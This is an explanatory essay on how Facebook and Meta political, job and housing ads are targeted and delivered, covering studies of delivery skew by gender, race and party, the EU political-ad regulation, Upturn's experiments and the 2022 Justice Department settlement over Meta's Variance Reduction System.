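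The researchers concluded that advertisers were getting around Meta's restrictions. The spending patterns support this, but using proxies was only part of what advertisers did. They spent the most on openly civic interests such as "Politics" and "Community issues," which hardly skewed, and an interest's partisan skew explained only about a fifth of the variation in which party spent more on targeting it. Advertisers who targeted Black voters through a television show may also have been trying either to get them to vote or to keep them at home. The researchers often could not tell which, because the weekly summaries did not connect the targeting to particular ads.

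### Targeted and reached audiences in Germany

Researchers with access to Meta's restricted dataset could match an ad's targeting to its delivery. *Systematic discrepancies in the delivery of political ads on Facebook and Instagram* (Bär, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) did this for 81,549 ads from the six main parties in Germany's 2021 federal election. The ads cost about €9.8 million and produced more than 1.1 billion impressions.

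The team compared the ages and genders each party had targeted with those of the people who saw its ads, giving more weight to ads that cost more. The far-right AfD reached about 13 percent more men than it had targeted. The Greens reached 5 percent more women and 8 percent fewer men. Every party except the AfD reached a younger audience than it had targeted.

The team attributed these gaps to Meta's delivery algorithm. The algorithm probably contributed, but the comparison lacks data on each ad's eligible audience, the same weakness the warehouse example has without that data. Nearly three quarters of the ads used criteria beyond age, gender and location, such as interests, behaviours and employers. If a party includes both genders but targets police officers, its eligible audience is mostly male before the algorithm affects who sees the ad.

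The data also left much of the variation in the cost of reaching voters unexplained. The AfD got about 203 impressions per euro and the Greens about 36. A model using all the researchers' data on targeting, demographics and the ads themselves accounted for 40 percent of the variation in impressions per euro. The rest could reflect Meta's pricing and delivery, or qualities of the ads that the model did not capture.

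*Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media* (Bär, Corso and colleagues, 2026) later covered more countries but with less targeting data. It examined about 110,000 ads from the 2024 European Parliament elections and focused on those that parties had not targeted by gender. With controls for content, age targeting and country, the gap between the male and female shares of viewers was 6.2 percentage points wider for populist parties than for others, which amounts to about three points more men in the audience.

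The researchers made no causal claim. Unlike the German study, they could see only the ages and genders that parties had targeted, not the interests, behaviours or locations. They therefore could not rule out that populist parties had targeted interests more common among men.

### The EU regulation and the end of political ads

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) would have made much of this information public by law. It has applied in full since 10 October 2025, according to the European Commission, and requires political ads to carry a label and state who paid for them and how much. Digital Watch's *Meta to pull all political ads in EU* says platforms must disclose how the ads are targeted. The regulation also requires platforms to get a user's explicit consent before using personal data to target political ads, and it bars them from using data that reveals ethnic origin,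 political opinions, religion or sexual orientation for targeting or delivery.

Google and Meta responded by withdrawing from political advertising in the EU. Google announced its withdrawal in *An update on political advertising in the European Union* (Kroeber-Riel, 2024), eleven months before the rules took full effect. In *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), Meta cited legal uncertainty and the restrictions on targeting and delivery, which it said would make ads less relevant. Politicians can still post on Facebook but cannot pay to promote their posts.

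Targeting limits alone do not explain both decisions, because Google had already restricted political advertisers to targeting by age, gender and location and so had less to lose. According to Search Engine Land's *Google to halt political ads in EU over new regulations*, one of Google's objections was that the law defined political ads broadly enough to include ads about issues, which had also been a problem for Facebook's archive. The EU now has stronger disclosure rules for political ads, but they apply to far fewer ads.

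### When software picks the audience

Outsiders would learn less from complete targeting data in 2026 than in 2018, because advertisers now leave more of the choice of audience to software. Meta's Advantage+ audience tool treats many of the characteristics an advertiser enters as suggestions, and can show the ad to other people who seem likely to respond. In 2021, the German parties spent more on excluding groups than on selecting them. Bär and colleagues took this as a sign that most parties were already relying on broad audiences and letting Meta find the right people within them.

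More ads will therefore resemble the warehouse ad, whose targeting record is accurate but almost empty. This strengthens Rieke and Bogen's case for publishing who saw each ad. It also makes that data easier to interpret, because the eligible audience for a very broad ad is close to the platform's whole adult user base in that area, which outsiders can estimate. Targeting data is still useful for ads that use custom lists or firm limits such as location.

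An advertiser that no longer picks its audience can still influence who sees an ad by choosing the picture, the wording and the result the software should pursue, such as clicks or purchases. The seven kinds of data Upturn asked for include the picture and the wording but not the chosen result. An updated request would add that result and ask Meta to mark which of an advertiser's targeting choices were limits and which were only suggestions.

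## Upturn's experiments on who is shown an ad

For most ads, Facebook gave only the advertiser a breakdown by age, gender and location of the people who had seen the ad. Upturn's staff and a group of university computer scientists therefore had to buy ads themselves to study who was shown them.

Upturn described an early test in a friend-of-the-court brief filed with its *Motion for Administrative Relief for Leave to File Brief as Amicus Curiae* (2018). In June 2018 it had paid Facebook to run an ad for a bus-driver job, targeted at all US users over 18, more than 200 million people. Facebook showed the ad to about 10,200 of them, and 80 percent were men. Facebook had explained in its help pages how this could happen. If men responded to an ad more often and more cheaply than women, the software would spend more of the budget on men. But Upturn had no second ad to compare with this one, so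 it could not rule out other causes, such as competing bids.

### The argument about Section 230

Upturn filed the brief in *Onuoha v. Facebook*, a class action over discrimination in housing and other ads. Facebook had asked the court to dismiss the case under Section 230, the US law that shields internet services from liability for what other people post. It argued that advertisers were "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ads." The bus-driver ad was evidence against this, since Facebook had chosen which 10,200 people saw it from the audience of all adults that Upturn had selected.

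In *Section 230 should not fully immunize Facebook's Ad Platform*, Rieke, Koepke and Bogen summarize the two ways Upturn thought Facebook had gone beyond hosting other people's content. Facebook built lookalike audiences without telling advertisers who was in them, and it decided who within any audience would see an ad. Upturn accepted that courts had protected services whose algorithms steered users toward unlawful content. But a housing ad is usually lawful whoever reads it. If Facebook steers the ad away from Black users, the harm comes from the steering, regardless of the ad's wording.

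I find this persuasive, but Upturn's fallback argument was weaker. It relied on a 2008 ruling against Roommates.com, which had required users to state their sex and other characteristics and then matched them using the answers. Facebook mostly inferred these characteristics from behaviour, so Upturn had to argue that users "cannot help but reveal" them. The parties settled in 2019, before the court ruled on either argument.

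### Inferring race from location

Early tests by Hannah Masuga, a fellow at Upturn, inspired the first full study, *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019). The team, which included Bogen and Rieke as well as researchers from Northeastern University and the University of Southern California, spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of ads.

Facebook reported the gender and media market of the people who saw an ad but not their race, so the researchers inferred race from location. Using North Carolina's public voter records, which give each voter's race, they took 400,000 white voters from the Raleigh and Wilmington areas and 400,000 Black voters from areas including Charlotte and Greensboro, and uploaded them as a single custom audience. When Facebook reported that someone in Raleigh had seen the ad, they counted that person as white. They also built a second audience,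 with Black voters from Raleigh and white voters from Charlotte, to cancel out differences between the regions. About 10 percent of deliveries went to people outside both areas, whose race they could not infer.

### Separating content from competition and clicks

Ali and colleagues ran identical ads on daily budgets of $1 to $50 to isolate the effect of competition between advertisers. Men made up over 55 percent of the audience on the smallest budgets and under 45 percent on the largest. This fits an earlier theory that women cost more to reach, so advertisers with small budgets lose more of the auctions for them. An employer could therefore end up with a mostly male audience just by setting a low budget.

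In the other experiments, the researchers ran the ads they were comparing at the same time, with the same budget and target audience. The ads faced the same rival bidders, so any difference in who saw them had to come from the ads themselves. More than 75 percent of the people shown a bodybuilding ad were men, and more than 90 percent of those shown a cosmetics ad were women. The ads' pictures accounted for most of the difference.

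Users might still have caused the skew by clicking on different ads. To test this, the researchers took five pictures likely to appeal to men and five likely to appeal to women, and made them 98 percent transparent. People saw a white square, but software could still read the image. Among all US adults, men made up about 58 percent of the audience for the invisible masculine pictures and 44 percent for the feminine ones. In the researchers' custom audiences, the shares were closer, at 43 and 39 percent.

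Users could not see the pictures, so their reactions to them could not have caused the split. Facebook's software was almost certainly classifying the images and using the result to choose an audience. Visible versions of the same pictures produced much the same split, which suggests that users' reactions added little. However, most of the study's ads ran for only about six hours, and reactions may matter more in a longer campaign.

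### Jobs and housing

Ali and colleagues then advertised 11 kinds of job, linking each ad to real listings. They ran five versions of each ad, picturing a white man, a white woman, a Black man, a Black woman or nobody, so that the results would not depend on who was pictured. In the most skewed cases, lumber-industry ads reached an audience that was 90 percent men and 72 percent white, supermarket cashier ads reached an audience that was 85 percent women, and taxi-driver ads reached an audience that was 75 percent Black.

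The gender figures are more reliable than the racial figures because they came directly from Facebook. The job ads used only one arrangement of the voter lists, with all the white voters in one set of regions and all the Black voters in the other. If people around Raleigh were more interested in lumber work, the method would have recorded that as a racial difference.

The researchers dealt with this problem in the housing experiment by running every ad on both mirror-image audiences. The share of Black users among those who saw the ads ranged from about 51 percent for cheap houses for sale to about 73 percent for luxury rentals. A generic ad for Google reached an audience that was roughly 72 percent Black, so the ads for cheap houses were the exception, with a much larger share of white viewers than an ad unrelated to housing.

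Like the hypothetical warehouse ad, the job ads reached a skewed audience despite neutral targeting. The housing ads showed that a breakdown by age, gender and location can miss such a skew. Their audiences hardly differed by gender, so an investigator with the kind of table Facebook publishes for political ads would probably have seen nothing wrong. She also could not have used the voter lists to check a real landlord's ad, because that method works only for someone who chooses the ad's target audience.

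The researchers' findings covered only their own ads, and they did not call every skew discrimination. Real employers run longer campaigns and may ask Facebook to aim for job applications instead of clicks. Still, the study answered a claim Facebook had made when the US housing department accused it of discrimination in March 2019, that there was "no evidence" its delivery system played a part. After the study came out, a spokesperson told reporters that Facebook had been examining the system and was exploring more changes. The company also asked the researchers to label their racial figures as estimates, which they did.

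### The price of reaching the other side

*Ad Delivery Algorithms* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019), which Rieke co-wrote and which appeared at a conference in 2021, applied the same approach to political ads. The team spent about $13,700 on ads, mostly copies of real ads for Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders. They again used voter records in place of data that Facebook withheld, this time with registered Democrats in one set of regions and registered Republicans in the other. Democrats made up about 69 percent of the audience for the Sanders ad and 39 percent for the Trump ad. They made up 47 percent of the audience for a neutral ad that ran at the same time and encouraged people to vote, so compared with that ad, the Sanders ad skewed toward Democrats and the Trump ad toward Republicans.

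The researchers next tested whether a campaign could reach users with opposing politics by targeting them directly. They used Facebook's own categories of liberal and conservative users, asked Facebook to reach as many different people as possible, and capped how often each person could see an ad. On the first day, Facebook charged $15.39 per thousand impressions to show conservatives a Sanders ad and $10.98 to show them a Trump ad. After a week, the Trump ad had reached 21,792 conservatives and the Sanders ad 17,964, about 18 percent fewer. Reaching a thousand liberals, by contrast, cost more than $40 with the Trump ad and about $21 with the Sanders ad.

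Any dislike users had for the other side's ads could not alone explain why Facebook charged more to show them. To test this, the team made three copies of an ad with an American flag and an invitation to register to vote. All three took users to the same government site, but when Facebook's computers checked the links, the team's server sent them a copy of the Trump site, a copy of the Sanders site or a neutral page. Reaching conservatives still cost up to 1.5 times as much when Facebook's computers had received the Sanders copy, even though users saw identical ads.

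Facebook told reporters that nobody should be surprised if a candidate's ads went to people likely to be interested in the candidate. This defence is reasonable when the campaign wants to rally supporters. But a campaign that wants to persuade opponents pays extra, and the ranges in the Ad Library are too broad to show how much.

The team found no significant skew among people who had donated to the campaigns, perhaps because Facebook had too little information about them. The skew also tended to be weaker in larger audiences. The small budgets were realistic, since 82 percent of the political ads in Facebook's archive cost less than $100 each, but the results may not hold for a presidential campaign's largest ad purchases.

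### Taking gender out of the inputs

In March 2019, Facebook settled a lawsuit by the National Fair Housing Alliance and other groups. It replaced lookalike audiences for housing, job and credit ads with Special Ad Audiences, which worked the same way but ignored age, gender, ZIP code and several other profile fields. In *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2019), Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues tested whether the change made the audiences less skewed. Rieke was again a co-author.

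For gender, the researchers gave both tools the same lists of 10,000 New York voters and compared who received an identical ad. For race and party, they ran no ads and used Facebook's audience estimates. For example, they built an audience from 10,000 white voters in North Carolina, then excluded a separate list of 900,000 white voters. The drop in the estimate showed how many people on the longer list were in the audience. They repeated this with a long list of Black voters and compared the two shares.

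| Source list | What the researchers measured | Lookalike | Special Ad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All women | Women among those who saw the ad | 96.1% | 91.2% |
| White voters | Share of the white list included / share of the Black list | 42.0% / 16.9% | 35.8% / 10.4% |
| Black voters | Share of the Black list included / share of the white list | 61.0% / 16.0% | 62.3% / 12.3% |
| Democrats | Share of the Democratic list included / share of the Republican list | 51.6% / 31.8% | 42.2% / 25.8% |
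| Republicans | Share of the Republican list included / share of the Democratic list | 50.0% / 28.1% | 47.0% / 25.0% |

Removing gender from the inputs barely changed the result, because other data Facebook had about people acted as proxies for it. For race and party, the ratio between the two shares was at least as large with the new tool as with the old one, although the racial skew was slightly smaller when the team repeated the test on 20 more pairs of lists. Sapiezynski and colleagues called the racial results only suggestive, because most people in the audiences were on neither list.

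They also simulated an employer, Facebook itself, looking for people like its current staff. They generated about 12 million possible email addresses ending in @fb.com, about 11,000 of which matched accounts, and built a Special Ad Audience from the matches. Men made up 88 percent of the people reached by a job ad sent to this audience, compared with 54 percent for an audience built from random phone numbers. The researchers believed that Facebook had done what it agreed to do in the settlement, but that the remedy did not work.

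### The 2022 settlement

The Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022 and settled the same day, in its first case against algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. The department alleged that Meta's delivery software relied partly on race, sex and other protected characteristics to decide who received housing ads. Meta agreed to stop using Special Ad Audiences for those ads and to build a system that would reduce skew by sex and race in who saw them. It also paid a penalty of $115,054, which was the legal maximum but a trivial sum for the company.

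Meta called the result the Variance Reduction System and voluntarily extended it to job and credit ads. Bogen, who had helped document the problem at Upturn, was by then at Meta and co-wrote the technical paper on the system. The settlement required Meta to change ads' audiences, which went beyond the data on audiences that *Leveling the Platform* had asked for.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain how the system works. It compares each group's share of the ad's impressions with a benchmark, which is the group's share of all the ads that the eligible audience saw in the previous 30 days. The gap between them is the variance:

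$$V = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{g}\left|E_g - D_g\right|$$

Here *E* is the benchmark share for group *g* and *D* is the group's share of the ad's impressions. Suppose the warehouse ad from the previous section has a benchmark of half men and half women, and 80 percent of its impressions go to men. Its variance is 0.3, so 30 percent of the impressions would have to move from men to women to match the benchmark.

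Meta's software measures the variance while the ad runs and raises or lowers the advertiser's bids for particular users to reduce it. Users report their own gender, and Meta estimates race from surname and ZIP code. According to the Justice Department, Meta had until the end of 2023 to reduce the variance by sex to 10 percent or less for 91.7 percent of housing ads, and the variance by estimated race to the same level for 81 percent. These targets applied to ads with at least 1,000 impressions.

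Imana and colleagues found that Meta could meet such targets without helping anyone. If the warehouse ad goes once to 8,000 men and 2,000 women, Meta can reach the 10 percent threshold by showing it to 5,000 fewer men. The audience is then 60 percent men, but no more women have seen the ad. Meta could also show it repeatedly to the same women. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an Upturn guide to the evaluation, gives an extreme example in which 100 men see an ad once and one woman sees it 100 times, for a variance of zero. Rieke and Bogen had asked Facebook in 2018 for reach instead of impressions, and this example shows why the difference matters.

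Each ad also counts equally toward the targets, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million. Meta could have complied by applying the system only to ads with few impressions, though Imana and colleagues do not show that it did.

The researchers tested Meta's system by running pairs of identical ads, one with the system and one without. The system reduced the variance but raised the advertiser's cost for each person reached. When the researchers instead divided an ad's budget between groups, they reached more people in every group at a lower cost than with Meta's system. This suggests that the extra cost came from Meta's design and was not necessary for fairer delivery.

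Outside checks were limited. Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and paid with the Justice Department's consent, recalculated the figures from data Meta supplied and ran no test ads. The department's web page on the case lists five Guidehouse reports, the last updated in December 2024. The court's oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. Neither the department nor Meta appears to have announced an extension, and it is unclear whether Meta still runs the system.

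### Trucking jobs and life insurance

The system never covered age, which was Rieke and Bogen's concern about the recruitment ads in 2018. In December 2022, the group Real Women in Trucking, with Upturn's help, filed a charge against Meta with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles complaints of job discrimination. The group alleged that Facebook steered job ads by age as well as gender, which kept women and older people from seeing openings such as truck-driving jobs. The commission handles charges confidentially, and no outcome appears to be public.

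Under US civil rights law, an employer or platform can be liable for a neutral practice that harms one group more than others, even if it did not intend the harm. This principle, known as disparate impact, fits skewed ad delivery well because it does not require anyone at Meta to have intended lumber ads to go to men. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, which has made them less likely to pursue such cases.

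Private plaintiffs can still sue under state law, and in California they have had some success. Samantha Liapes sued Facebook on behalf of women and older people, alleging that it had kept insurance ads from them through both its targeting tools and its own delivery algorithm. A trial court dismissed the case, but a California appeals court revived it in September 2023. In *Liapes v. Facebook*, the appeals court held that she had stated a claim under the state's civil rights law and that Section 230 did not protect Facebook at that stage. The court relied on the Roommates.com ruling, as Upturn had in its fallback argument five years earlier. It had to assume that Liapes's allegations were true, and it did not decide whether Facebook had withheld the ads.
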